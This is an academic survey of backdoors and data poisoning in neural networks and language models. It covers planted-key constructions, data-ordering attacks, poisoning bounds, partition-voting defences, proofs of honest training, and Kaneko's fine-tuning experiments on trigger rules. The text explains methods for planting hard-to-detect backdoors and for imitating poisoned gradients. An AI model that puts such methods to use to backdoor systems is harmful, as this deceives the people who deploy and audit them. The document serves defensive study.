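Bogdanov and colleagues extend the approach to networks with many layers. The first layer of their network is a matrix $A$ that compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$. Its entries are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution and stay fixed during training. Random compression roughly preserves the distances between inputs, so the later layers can still learn from the result. Training may change those layers freely, as long as they don't magnify or shrink differences too much. The inputs must be integers from a limited range, such as pixel brightness values.

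The attacker picks a secret vector $z$ whose entries are all +1 or −1. He then draws each row of $A$ from a Gaussian distribution, but replaces its component along $z$ so that the inner product with $z$ is almost zero. As a result,

$$A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax,$$

and the later layers produce nearly the same output for $x+z$ as for $x$. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe a similar variant of the Fourier construction, in which the planted inner products are whole numbers and adding the key leaves every cosine unchanged.

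The owner of this backdoor therefore cannot choose the output, but he can alter any input while barely changing the output. If a system matched images by comparing the model's outputs, he could make an altered picture pass for the original. Under standard lattice assumptions, no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. The owner's advantage grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$, reduced by factors that depend on the size and the later layers of the network. As in the Fourier construction, an outsider who sees an input and its altered version can obtain the key by subtracting one from the other.

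Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use. A trainer can prove that he made the model by revealing $z$, since anyone can then check with two queries that the model gives nearly the same output for $z$ as for an input of zeros.

The undetectability in this construction is statistical and does not depend on a limit on the detector's computing time. The total variation distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any event $E$:

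$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)=\sup_E\,\bigl|P(E)-Q(E)\bigr|.$$

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the distance between clean and backdoored networks, including all their weights, is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor. This distance limits how much better than guessing any test for the backdoor can do, however long it runs.

The two kinds of network can be so close because a clean first layer almost always has vectors like $z$ too. Some of the $2^n$ candidates happen to have inner products near zero with every row, but an honest trainer has no feasible way to find one. The attacker knows such a vector for his nearly ordinary matrix because he chose the vector first. His procedure favours matrices that have many such vectors, and most of the proof goes into showing that the number of these vectors varies little from matrix to matrix.

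The remaining difference is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and an efficient test can detect it. Fixing the inner product with $z$ removes almost all variation in one direction from each row, so the sum of the squared weights is slightly smaller than it should be. For a layer that compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, the expected shortfall is about 0.07 standard deviations, which would give a test based on it an advantage of roughly 0.03. The guarantee therefore covers detectors with unlimited time, unlike that of Goldwasser and colleagues, but allows detectors a larger advantage.

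Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the method on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing. Their first layer compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier that used the network's output reached about 89 per cent accuracy, compared with at most 84 per cent for purely linear models, so the fixed random layer did not prevent useful learning. The outputs for a picture of an ankle boot and its altered version were much closer together than the outputs for two different boots. The theorem gives little assurance for a network this small, where the factor $2^{n/m}$ is only about 8 and the sum-of-squares test would have an advantage of roughly 0.16.

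They also measured how hard it is to find a planted vector in single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The planted vectors produced outputs of length around $10^{-10}$, while the shortest outputs found by three search algorithms had lengths of 0.03 to 0.13. However, the planted inner products were much smaller than the theorem allows, so the matrices were no longer statistically close to clean ones. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that every efficient test would still fail to tell them apart, but leave the question open.

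### When training changes the planted part

In these constructions, training never changes the planted numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues fit only the last layer (or, in the ReLU version, the threshold), and Bogdanov and colleagues train every layer except the first. In ordinary training, gradient descent changes every layer.

Full training, which updates every layer, would not make the Fourier backdoor easier to detect. The argument about the auditor's test applies to any efficient procedure that starts from the planted numbers. If no efficient test can tell the starting weights from clean ones, none can tell the finished networks apart either. However, full training might stop the backdoor from working.

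In the example with one feature, if training moved $g$ from $(0.7,\,0.9)$ to $(0.8,\,1.1)$, its inner product with the key would rise from 2.5 to 3, and adding the key would no longer change the cosine. Whether training does this depends on the data, because each step of plain gradient descent in this network changes $g$ by a combination of the training inputs in the batch. The inner product with the key therefore changes only if those inputs have a component along the key. If the key altered only pixels that are black (zero) in every training image, the planted half-integers would remain.

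Ordinary data offer no such guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in the starting weights that persists through repeated gradient descent. Bogdanov and colleagues avoid the question by keeping the first layer fixed.

Whether an honest training run protects against a backdoor therefore depends on which inputs to training the attacker controls, and on whether gradient descent changes the part of the network that holds his secret. A proof that the contractor ran the right code on the right data would not be enough unless it also covered the random numbers. An attacker who controls only training data has a harder task than either attacker in these proofs, because he cannot place anything in a fixed layer.

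### The order of the training data

An attacker who uses the random numbers to order the training examples can influence every step of gradient descent, so he does not depend on a secret in the starting weights surviving training.

Order matters because each gradient depends on the weights that the previous step left behind. Suppose training takes one step on batch $A$ and one on batch $B$. To leading order, the final weights differ from those of the reverse order by

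$$\eta^2\bigl(H_B\nabla L_A-H_A\nabla L_B\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, and $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the matrices of second derivatives of the loss on each batch. One swap has a tiny effect, but a training run offers the attacker very many choices.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, turned this into an attack that neither adds nor alters examples. The malicious code could sit in the disk, the operating system or the software that samples the data. It trains a stand-in model alongside the real one, ranks examples by their loss on the stand-in, and feeds them to the real model in a harmful order. On CIFAR-10, moving examples between batches reduced the best test accuracy from about 91 per cent to between 26 and 31 per cent. The networks reached that level only during the first pass through the data, before the reordering began.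 When the attacker kept the batches intact and changed only their order, accuracy fell by 11 to 12 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on a collection of news texts.

To plant a backdoor, the attacker imitates poisoned data. He works out the gradient that a batch with triggers would produce and looks for genuine examples whose combined gradient is similar. In formal terms, he tries to minimise

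$$\bigl\|\nabla L(\text{poisoned batch})-\nabla L(\text{genuine batch})\bigr\|.$$

An exact match is infeasible to find, but random sampling came close enough. On CIFAR-10, the triggers worked 91 per cent of the time when the attacker could read the model being trained, and 68 per cent when he had only the stand-in model. Both figures varied considerably between runs. For comparison, triggers planted by altering the training data worked 99 per cent of the time.

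Shumailov and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls the order of the training data can produce a backdoor through ordinary gradient descent, without planting anything in a fixed layer. They did not prove that the backdoor is undetectable. A company that recorded the contents of each batch could compare the record with a random order it had drawn itself. Some versions of the attack also repeat or omit examples, which a simple count would reveal.

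*The Order Is The Message* (2026) considers a teacher model that selects a student model's training data and also controls their order. A signal in the order would consist of correlations between batches, so it would leave the overall dataset unchanged and would not show up within any single batch. The paper proposes having an independent process randomise the order. The scenario is hypothetical, but in the accompanying experiment several measurements, such as the correlation between the gradients of successive batches, distinguished a coherent order from an incoherent one.

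An attacker who controls only training data can't choose the order of the examples, but he can write poisoned examples himself, so he doesn't have to search for genuine ones whose gradients imitate a poisoned one.

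## Attackers who choose only training data, and the defences this allows

The stranger who writes web pages can reach the model only through the company's own training run. Let $D$ be the clean data, $P$ the poison and $r$ the random numbers of training. Every model that a poisoner can produce then has the form

$$M=\mathrm{Train}(D\cup P;\ r),$$

where he chooses $P$ but has no say over $r$, the clean data or the training procedure. The weight-setting attacker can deliver any $M$ he likes, and the randomness attacker can deliver $\mathrm{Train}(D;\ r)$ for any $r$ he likes. If a poisoner can also alter or delete existing pages, the company trains on some $D'$ that differs from $D$ in a limited number of places.

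A poisoner usually writes his pages before the company draws the random numbers used in training, so the pages have to work in most runs. They also stay in the training data, where someone may find them.

The formula still allows the attacker enough data to pass on a secret. A hundred pages of 1,000 tokens each, written with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, can carry about 1.7 million bits, while a typical cryptographic key has 256. A small poison budget therefore does not rule out a cryptographic trigger rule, but it is harder to determine what gradient descent learns from the pages.

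### Versions of the poisoner

Theorists disagree about what a poisoner may write. Kaneko lets the trigger rule affect only the labels and requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution on which the backdoor has to work, so the poisoner cannot craft an input for its effect on the gradients. This attacker is otherwise powerful, because he labels the whole training sample and may choose the distribution with the trigger rule in mind. He may even run the training himself, as long as the architecture, the starting weights and the other random numbers do not depend on the trigger rule. Someone who writes web pages, by contrast, writes whole examples but only a few of them.

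The attacker may control a fixed number of training examples, a fixed share of the data or all of it. A fixed number becomes a smaller share as the corpus grows, which helps the defender if the attack's success depends on the share. An attacker who supplies all the data can teach the model anything it can learn through the training procedure, and the defender has no honest examples.

A stranger may also not know which architecture the company uses. Proofs that a defence works generally assume that he knows it, because a guarantee that depended on his not knowing would no longer hold once the company published its design.

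### How far poison can lower accuracy

Leslie Valiant proposed the first formal model of a poisoner in 1985, a year after he introduced PAC learning. Each time the learner asks for an example, an attacker supplies one of his own with fixed probability $\beta$. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of inputs and the current state of the learner. Theorists call this malicious noise.

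Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that for almost any class of rules, no learner can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ unless

$$\beta<\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

Their proof makes two different rules look the same to the learner. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, 10 per cent of the positive examples (those with label 1) are an input $u$ under rule A and an input $w$ under rule B. The other 90 per cent are an input $v$ under both rules. If A is correct, the attacker inserts $w$ with a positive label, and if B is correct, he inserts $u$. When he controls one example in eleven, the learner sees $u$, $v$ and $w$ in the proportions 1 : 9 : 1 in both cases. The attacker disguises the negative examples in the same way. The learner can then only guess which rule is correct, and a wrong guess misclassifies 10 per cent of the positive examples.

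A learner can come close to this limit. Kearns and Li also showed that if $\beta$ is below $\varepsilon/4$, a rule that disagrees with the fewest examples in a large enough sample will probably have an error below $\varepsilon$. An attacker who controls 1 per cent of the examples therefore cannot push the error much above 4 per cent. However, finding such a rule may be computationally infeasible.

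A learner can tolerate far more noise when the noise is random than when an attacker chooses it. Angluin and Laird showed that some classes remain efficiently learnable when random noise flips almost half of the labels. Random errors partly cancel out, but the attacker in the example places all his errors where they do the most harm.

It may also matter whether the attacker can choose which honest examples to replace. Under malicious noise, he can corrupt only a random selection of examples. Under "nasty" noise, he sees the whole training set before picking which examples to corrupt. A stranger who only adds pages resembles the malicious attacker, because the honest pages are still a fair sample. Someone who can edit any page of an online encyclopaedia is closer to the nasty attacker.

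Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compared malicious noise, where the attacker corrupts a random subset of the training examples, with nasty noise, where the attacker chooses which examples to corrupt. For polynomial-time learners that must succeed on every distribution of inputs, this choice gives the attacker essentially no advantage. Any class that is efficiently learnable under malicious noise is also efficiently learnable under nasty noise at the same noise rate, with an error at most 1.01 times as large.

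The result can be very different for a single known distribution. Assuming one-way functions exist, Blanc and colleagues construct classes in which an efficient learner reaches high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate $\eta$, but no efficient learner reaches even 51 per cent under nasty noise at a rate of $\eta/1000$. The same holds with any constant in place of 1,000. The theorem shows that a defence proved to work against one attacker may not work against the other. Because the classes are artificial, it does not imply that editing pages would be a thousand times as effective as adding them.

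The gap shrinks to a factor of two for learners that ignore contradictions, meaning their output stays the same if someone adds the same input twice with opposite labels. Ordinary gradient descent does not quite meet this condition, because with the usual loss function a contradictory pair pulls the model's estimate for that input towards one half.

These bounds all limit the average error on ordinary inputs, where a backdoored model behaves normally, so they do little to rule out backdoors. If one query in a million contains a trigger, a model can produce the attacker's chosen output on every triggered query and still have an error rate of one in a million.

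### Poisoning a single answer

An attacker who cares about one particular input can concentrate his whole budget on it. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, worked out how well a learner can resist him. Chance draws a training set and one test input from the same distribution. The attacker sees both, replaces up to a share $\eta$ of the training examples and wins if the learner gets the test input wrong. The learner does not know which input he has in mind. If some rule in the class fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest error that a learner can guarantee is

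$$\Theta(d\,\eta),$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, up to a level at which the learner does little better than guess.

A learner cannot do better because rare inputs are easy to attack. An input that makes up a share $\eta$ of the data appears in about $\eta n$ of the $n$ training examples, few enough for the attacker to replace them all. With VC dimension $d$, there can be about $d$ such inputs whose labels are unrelated, so the other examples don't help the learner recover the missing label. These inputs together make up about $d\eta$ of the data, so the target is one of them with roughly that probability. An attacker who can only add examples could achieve much the same by adding an equal number with the opposite label.

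Hanneke and colleagues reach this limit by splitting the training set into about $7\eta n$ parts, training a separate model on each and letting the models vote. The attacker can corrupt at most about one part in seven, so the vote is wrong only if at least about 5/14 of the models would have erred on the target without the attack. Each part contains about $1/(7\eta)$ examples, so a model trained on it with the predictor of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth errs with probability at most about $7d\eta$. The vote therefore fails with probability at most about $20d\eta$. For a class with VC dimension $d=100$ and one poisoned example in 100,000, that is 2 per cent. For a network with a VC dimension of a billion, the bound is informative only if the attacker controls fewer than one example in 20 billion.

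Web text does not follow an exact rule, since the same opening words can continue in many ways. Theorists call learning in this setting agnostic, and a poisoner can do more damage in it. Suppose a learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and predicts the next toss by majority. Without interference it is right half the time. The number of heads rarely strays more than 200 from 5,000, so an attacker who knows the next toss can make the learner wrong almost every time by changing 200 tosses to tip the majority the other way. Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner has this weakness on some distribution, where a small amount of poison raises its error to about twice that of the best rule in the class.

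Randomness in the learner helps limit the damage from poisoning. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) describes a learner that picks its rule at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially as a rule makes more errors on the training data, so a few changed examples shift the probabilities only slightly. The learner's error exceeds that of the best rule by at most about $\sqrt{d\eta}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no learner can do substantially better. With $d=100$ and one poisoned example in 100,000, $\sqrt{d\eta}$ is about 0.03, while $d\eta$ is 0.001.

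Chornomaz and colleagues also proved that, in this model, the attacker gains nothing from seeing the learner's random numbers before choosing the poisoned data. For every learner that resists an attacker who cannot see its random numbers, another learner does as well against an attacker who can. An attacker who can choose the random numbers is much more powerful, as Goldwasser and colleagues showed with their planted Fourier features.

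The test input in these theorems comes from the same distribution as the clean data, but an input with a backdoor trigger usually doesn't. The trigger may contain a phrase that no ordinary user would type, so an average over ordinary inputs gives no weight to inputs that contain it.

### The Alignment Research Center's variants

In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker chooses the function itself. The Alignment Research Center points out that in a data-poisoning version of the game, the original function would have to be learned from a dataset, and the attacker could alter a certain fraction of that dataset.

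This would help the defender considerably, because he could relearn the function from the original examples, most of which the attacker never tampered with, instead of relying on labels from the suspect function.

The center suggests three other ways to restrict the attacker. One is to limit his computation. A limit of polynomial time would not be enough, since the attack with obfuscated, punctured functions already runs in polynomial time. A useful limit would have to be tighter, perhaps proportional to the computation available to the defender.

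Another variant would give the defender a record of all the attacker's computations, as an analogy for watching a model being trained. That record would contain the secret key of the punctured function, which would reveal the trigger. A company that trains on web pages can record every step of its own training run, but not the computations an attacker did on his own computer to produce his pages, so any key he used may be missing from the company's record.

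The remaining variant lets the attacker choose the trigger, as long as it meets a formal condition that takes a lot of computation to check. This would suit a poisoner better than the original game's random trigger, because poisoners normally choose their own triggers. The post proves nothing about any of these variants.

### Voting among separately trained models

A company can obtain a guarantee for any individual input, including one with a trigger. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, devised the method for image classifiers. Applied to documents, it would work as follows:

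1. A hash function, which turns each document into a number, assigns it to one of $k$ parts. The result depends only on the document itself, so adding other documents cannot move it to a different part.
2. The company trains one model on each part. It sorts the documents first and fixes the random numbers in advance, so that each part always produces the same model.
3. When an input arrives, all $k$ models answer and the most common answer wins.

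Since each document belongs to one part, adding or removing one can change at most one vote.

Suppose 1,000 models vote on an input. The leading answer gets 600 votes, the runner-up 300, and the other 100 are scattered. An attacker's best move is to turn votes for the leader into votes for the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two each time. After 149 such changes, the leader still wins by 451 to 449. After 150 there is a tie at 450. With $n_1$ votes for the leader and $n_2$ for the runner-up, the number of added documents that certainly cannot change the answer is

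$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-1}{2}\right\rfloor=\left\lfloor\frac{600-300-1}{2}\right\rfloor=149,$$

or 150 if the leader wins ties. This number is the certificate for that input. An altered document counts twice, as a removal and an addition, because the new version may land in a different part. The certificate therefore covers 74 altered documents.

The certificate holds even though the company sees only the votes of models that may already have learned from poison. If the attacker added no more than 149 documents, removing them would leave the clean corpus, and the vote would have produced the same answer had the models been trained on that corpus. The attacker may know the hash function, the architecture, the random numbers and every other document. The argument also doesn't depend on the trigger rule $V$. Even if no efficient algorithm could reconstruct $V$, the attacker could influence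 at most 149 models, which is too few to change the result of the vote.

The certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. The clean models might already give a wrong answer when someone adds a certain phrase to the input. Wang and Feizi (2023) state in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the method stops a backdoor only if the trigger would fail without any poison.

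The certificate also depends on what the company counts as a document, because a person who owns one website can publish thousands of pages. The company could instead hash the name of the site, so that all its pages went to the same part. The certificate would then apply to a number of sites instead of a number of documents. An attacker would have to register more sites to gain more votes, but large sites would make the parts unequal in size.

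Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added training images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. If the attacker can change labels but not images, the company can trust the images, so each model can learn from all of them and use only the labels in its own part of the data. For CIFAR-10, this raised the certificate for at least half of the test images from nine additions to more than 300 changed labels. Proofs about a poisoner who controls only labels may therefore have little bearing on one who writes whole examples, as someone writing a web page does.

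Certifying an answer against more added documents requires splitting the corpus among more models, which leaves each model with less training data. If a model needs ten million documents to be useful, a corpus of ten billion is enough for 1,000 models. Even a unanimous vote would then certify the answer against only 499 added documents, or one for every 20 million in the corpus. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), no defence can improve on partitioning by more than a constant factor if the conjecture is true and the individual models learn from as little data as possible.

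### Why pretraining makes the vote expensive

Training many models need not take longer than training one, because each is trained on less data and can be smaller. Wang and Feizi tested this on about 1.3 million small photographs, dividing each network's width by the square root of the number of networks. Training took 5.3 hours for a single network and 2.9 hours for 16 narrower ones. Running the 16 networks took about six to eight times as long as running the single one, because each has to process every input.

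For a language model, the loss of data would probably matter more than the running time. A company with ten trillion tokens of text would have to train 1,000 models on ten billion tokens each, and much of what a large model can do depends on training on far more text than that. A vote among small models can correct their individual mistakes but can't supply knowledge that most of them lack.

Free text also makes it harder to count votes, because two models will rarely write the same paragraph. The models could vote on one token at a time, each continuing from the text agreed so far. The certificate for the whole reply would be the smallest certificate of any token in it. Ordinary prose has many places where several words would fit, and a split vote at any of them would leave the reply with almost no guarantee.

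A company could save money by pretraining one model on everything and partitioning only the much smaller post-training datasets. The certificate would then cover only the post-training data. If a stranger had used pages in the pretraining data to plant a backdoor, all 1,000 models would start with it.

### Why the vote does not bind a contractor

The certificate depends on a limit to how many votes one document can change, but no such limit applies to a contractor who delivers all the models himself. He could put the same signature check into all 1,000 models, so that they all vote for his answer when given a trigger. The formula would then correctly certify that adding 499 documents could not change this answer, but that would not help the company.

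The voting defence of Christiano and colleagues works against an attacker who chooses the function, but only if the trigger is chosen at random and the attacker changes very few of the function's outputs. If the attacker picks the trigger, no general guarantee is possible. Levine and Feizi can allow a poisoner to choose the trigger because they limit how much data the poisoner controls.

Voting can protect against dishonest contractors if the company hires many contractors. If 1,000 independent contractors each delivered one model, the same arithmetic would apply to the number of dishonest ones, so 149 of them could not change the result of a 600 to 300 vote.

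### Proofs of honest training

A company might instead ask its contractor to prove that he trained the model as agreed. The simplest check is to repeat the run and compare the weights, which takes as much computation as the original run. In principle, a cryptographic proof lets the company check with far less. The contractor first publishes a commitment to the data, a short string that binds him to their exact content. He then supplies a proof that the prescribed program, run on the committed data with the random numbers $r$, produces the delivered weights. The contractor needs a great deal of extra computation to generate the proof.

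This stops a contractor who writes a signature check into the weights after training, because he cannot feasibly prove that the altered weights are the output of the prescribed run. It also catches anyone who alters the training code.

The randomness attacker would pass, because everything he has to prove is true. Asking him to reveal the random numbers would not help, since Vaikuntanathan and colleagues note that his backdoor remains undetectable even then.

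The random numbers therefore need their own certificate. After the contractor has committed to the data, the company could draw a short random seed and require him to generate all further random numbers from it with a fixed program. The proof would also cover this step. The seed must be drawn after the commitment because a contractor who knew it in advance could choose data to suit it. He also must not be able to discard a run and ask for another seed, or he could repeat this until he got one he liked. If the seed also determines the order of the training examples, the proof rules out attacks that reorder them.

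A poisoner passes all these checks. The company would ask for a proof that the weights equal $\mathrm{Train}(D\cup P;\ r)$ for the committed data and a certified $r$, and every model he can produce has this form because his pages are part of the committed data. The proof does guarantee that his pages are still in the committed data, so if someone later discovers the backdoor, investigators can search the text the model learned from.

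If the contractor also supplies the data, the proof limits him to poisoning, but he still controls the whole training set. The danger he poses then depends on which backdoors he can plant through data alone.

The table sets out which attackers each check stops. "Fails" means that the attack fails and "passes" that it gets through.

| Attacker | Proof of honest training | The same proof with certified random numbers | Vote among models trained on separate parts |
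|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-setting attacker | Fails | Fails | No guarantee if he delivers the models |
| Someone who alters the training code | Fails | Fails | No guarantee if he alters it for all the models |
| Randomness attacker | Passes | Fails | No guarantee if he chooses the numbers for all the models |
| Someone who reorders the data | Passes, unless the proof covers the order | Fails, if the seed determines the order | No guarantee if he orders the data for all the models |
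| Poisoner with a few documents | Passes | Passes | Fails up to the certified number of documents, if the trigger needs poison to work |
| Poisoner who supplies all the data | Passes | Passes | No guarantee |

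## The proof that poisoned labels cannot install a cryptographic trigger rule

If a contractor supplies all the training data, the worst case for the company would be a cryptographically protected trigger rule. The attacker could keep making triggers, and nobody else could work out what they have in common. Kaneko argues that labels cannot teach a model such a rule, because if a model can learn the rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it the same way. Kaneko posted the preprint on 21 October 2026 and revised it two days later, so other researchers have had little time to check it or reply.

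### Installing a rule and reconstructing it

The attacker picks a trigger rule $V$ from a family of possible rules, for instance by drawing a secret key. He also picks the response the model should give to triggers. Let $B(M,x)=1$ if model $M$ gives that response to input $x$, and 0 otherwise.

Kaneko counts a rule as installed only if the model gives the response to most triggers and withholds it on most other inputs. A model that gave the response to everything would therefore fail, even though every trigger worked. If the model errs on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the triggers and at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the other inputs, then

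$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[B(M,x)\neq V(x)\bigr]\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs on which the backdoor has to work.

The training inputs are drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$. The attacker pairs each trigger with his response and every other input with an ordinary answer, and nothing else in the training procedure may depend on $V$. The defender receives the trained model, including its weights, and a sample of inputs from $\mathcal{D}$ labeled as triggers or non-triggers. The defender succeeds if he can reconstruct $V$ for fresh inputs from $\mathcal{D}$.

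### An attack that works is a learning algorithm

Suppose the attack works. Then anyone with labelled examples can do the following:

1. Pair each trigger in the sample with some fixed response and every other input with an ordinary answer.
2. Run the attacker's training procedure on these pairs.
3. To classify a fresh input, give it to the trained model and answer "trigger" if the fixed response comes out.

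With $S$ for the labelled sample and $r$ for the random numbers of training, this produces the classifier

$$h_S(x)=B\bigl(\mathrm{Train}(S;\ r),\ x\bigr).$$

The procedure, like the attack, uses $V$ only through the labels, so it classifies fresh inputs as accurately as the attacker's model and takes about as much computation. If the attacker's model errs on 4 per cent of inputs after training on 10,000 examples, so does the classifier. Kaneko's central lemma is that a training procedure that installs a rule from labelled examples is a learner for that rule.

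A defender can therefore reconstruct any rule that labels can install, using no more labelled examples than the attacker used. Labels also cannot install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples, because an efficient attack that installed it would be an algorithm for learning it.

Hardness has to be a property of a family of rules, because any single rule can be learned trivially by a program that already contains it. The attacker's procedure therefore has to work for a rule drawn at random from a large family. The rule also has to be hard to learn on $\mathcal{D}$ itself, because PAC learning requires success on every distribution and the lemma gives a learner only for the one on which the backdoor works.

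A network may be able to represent a rule that it cannot learn. Klivans and Servedio, whom Goldwasser and colleagues cite, showed that a depth-two network can decrypt a lattice-based cipher if its weights contain the secret key. An attacker who knows the key and sets the weights can build that network, but training on poisoned labels cannot produce it if no efficient learner can predict new labels from the examples.

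Keeping the key secret does not help the attacker. The key only selects one rule from the family, and the defender does not have to find it as long as his function gives the same answers as that rule. If the model needs the key to recognise triggers, the key must be in its weights, in the input or in an outside service. A key in the input is visible to anyone who holds a trigger. A key in the weights was either written there directly, which a poisoner cannot do, or extracted from the labels by training, which the defender's training run can also do.

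Obfuscation defeats the defender in the game of Christiano and colleagues, but it does not help a poisoner in Kaneko's proof. The defender in that proof trains a new model, so he never has to understand the delivered one. The new model would work as a classifier even if nobody could interpret its weights.

### Two rules with secret keys

Kaneko tested the argument on two families of rules about sequences of numbers. Both have secret keys, but only one family is easy to learn. They are easiest to follow with a sequence of four numbers between 0 and 15, such as $(3,\,12,\,7,\,9)$.

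In the single-position rule, the key is a position in the sequence, and an input is a trigger if the number in that position is at least 8. If the key is position 2, the example is a trigger because its second number is 12.

For the weighted-sum rule, the key is a list of weights, say $(5,\,2,\,11,\,6)$. The model has to multiply each number by its weight, add the products and take the remainder after division by 16. An input is a trigger if the remainder is at least 8. Here the sum is

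$$5\cdot 3+2\cdot 12+11\cdot 7+6\cdot 9=170,$$

which leaves a remainder of 10, so the example is again a trigger. If the last number changes from 9 to 10, the sum becomes 176, the remainder falls to 0 and the input is no longer a trigger.

A defender can find the single-position key by elimination. If $(3,\,12,\,7,\,9)$ is a trigger, the key must be position 2 or 4, since the other two numbers are below 8. If $(14,\,10,\,1,\,5)$ is also a trigger, only position 2 remains. Nothing similar works for the weighted sum, because every number affects the remainder and a small change in any of them can reverse the label. With four small numbers, a computer can try all 65,536 keys, but Kaneko used sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, which gives $2^{160}$ possible keys.

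Learning the weighted-sum rule is a case of Learning With Rounding, which is related to the lattice problems behind the planted Fourier features. Kaneko acknowledges that its cryptographic hardness applies to much longer sequences. For 16 numbers, he relies on the fact that gradient-based training fails on such rules, much as it does on parity. The experiment therefore tests only whether fine-tuning can install or reconstruct the rule at this length. Some other algorithm might still be able to reconstruct it.

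### What four language models learned

Kaneko fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker's version learned to answer triggers with one fixed sentence. Nine tenths of the fine-tuning data were ordinary instructions and answers, included to preserve the model's general abilities. The defender fine-tuned the same base model on a labelled sample of the same size to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an input was a trigger.

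In the main comparison, half of the 1,000 test inputs were triggers, so random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The attacker's accuracy is the average of the share of triggers that received the fixed sentence and the share of other inputs that did not. The table gives the range across the four models, each averaged over three runs.

| Triggers in the training data | Single position: attacker | Single position: defender | Weighted sum: attacker | Weighted sum: defender |
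|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

Attacker and defender improved together on the single-position rule, but neither improved on the weighted-sum rule. The models responded to some weighted-sum triggers, but just as often to other inputs. Llama, for example, produced the attacker's sentence for 30 per cent of fresh triggers and 30 per cent of fresh non-triggers.

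The models still reached an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.87 on the weighted-sum examples they were trained on. They had memorised many of the labels without finding the rule behind them, so the attack's failure was not due to the models ignoring the poison.

These results agree with the theorem but are a limited test of it. The attacker and defender started from the same model and trained on the same kind of data, with the same optimiser, learning rate and number of passes. The main difference was whether the model answered with a fixed sentence or with yes or no, so it would have been surprising if only one had learned the rule.

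The defender could have done much better on the single-position rule. Each labelled example eliminates about half of the wrong positions, so a program that knew the form of the rule would almost certainly find the right one among 16 after a dozen examples. The language models were barely above chance with 100 triggers. The attacker's sample size is therefore an upper limit on what a well-informed defender needs, and sometimes the defender needs far fewer examples.

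### Rules that require several strings

Most language-model backdoors in the literature use words or styles as triggers. In a second experiment, Kaneko used rules under which an input is a trigger only if it contains all of $k$ chosen strings, with $k$ from 1 to 10. The non-triggers included inputs missing some of the strings. Without these near misses, a defender would see only triggers and ordinary text and could not tell whether the rule required all of the strings or just one.

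The attacker and the defender each trained on samples of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 examples until their error fell to 5 per cent. Both needed more examples as $k$ grew. In the median of five runs, the defender needed either the same sample size as the attacker or the next size up, roughly three times as large. The defender never needed fewer examples. The theorem guarantees equal sample sizes only when the defender repeats the attacker's procedure, and this defender trained his model to give a different kind of answer.

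Kaneko then withheld the correct labels from the defender. The defender instead used Piccolo, a trigger-inversion method, which searches for strings that make the backdoored model more likely to give the attacker's response. The defender used those strings only to propose inputs, and labelled each input by running the backdoored model and checking whether it gave the response.

With one or two required strings, these labels worked as well as the correct ones. With three to eight, the defender needed about one step more data. Some runs with nine strings, and most with ten, did not reach the target within 10,000 examples. The defender's training was the same throughout, so the extra difficulty came from finding suitable inputs and labels. An attacker can therefore make reconstruction harder by making triggers harder to find, even when the rule itself is easy to learn.

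Kaneko also tried three published attacks whose triggers are harder to notice than a fixed word. Accuracy is again an average over the four models, with 10,000 triggers.

| Attack | What marks a trigger | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer | A sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| StyleBkd | A writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| BITE | A learned combination of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

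All three had evaded particular detectors in earlier work. That did not protect them from a defender with enough labelled triggers.

### Getting hold of a trigger

Kaneko concedes that the defender still has to obtain representative examples. This can be hard when the trigger is a password, such as a random 64-bit string that the poisoner puts in his training examples so that the model learns to respond to it. Rules of this kind have VC dimension 1, like the single-string functions of Christiano and colleagues, and a defender who sees one labelled example containing the trigger can read the password off it. (If other text surrounds the password, he may need a second example to compare.) The theorem is correct about this backdoor, since anyone who has the examples can reconstruct the rule.

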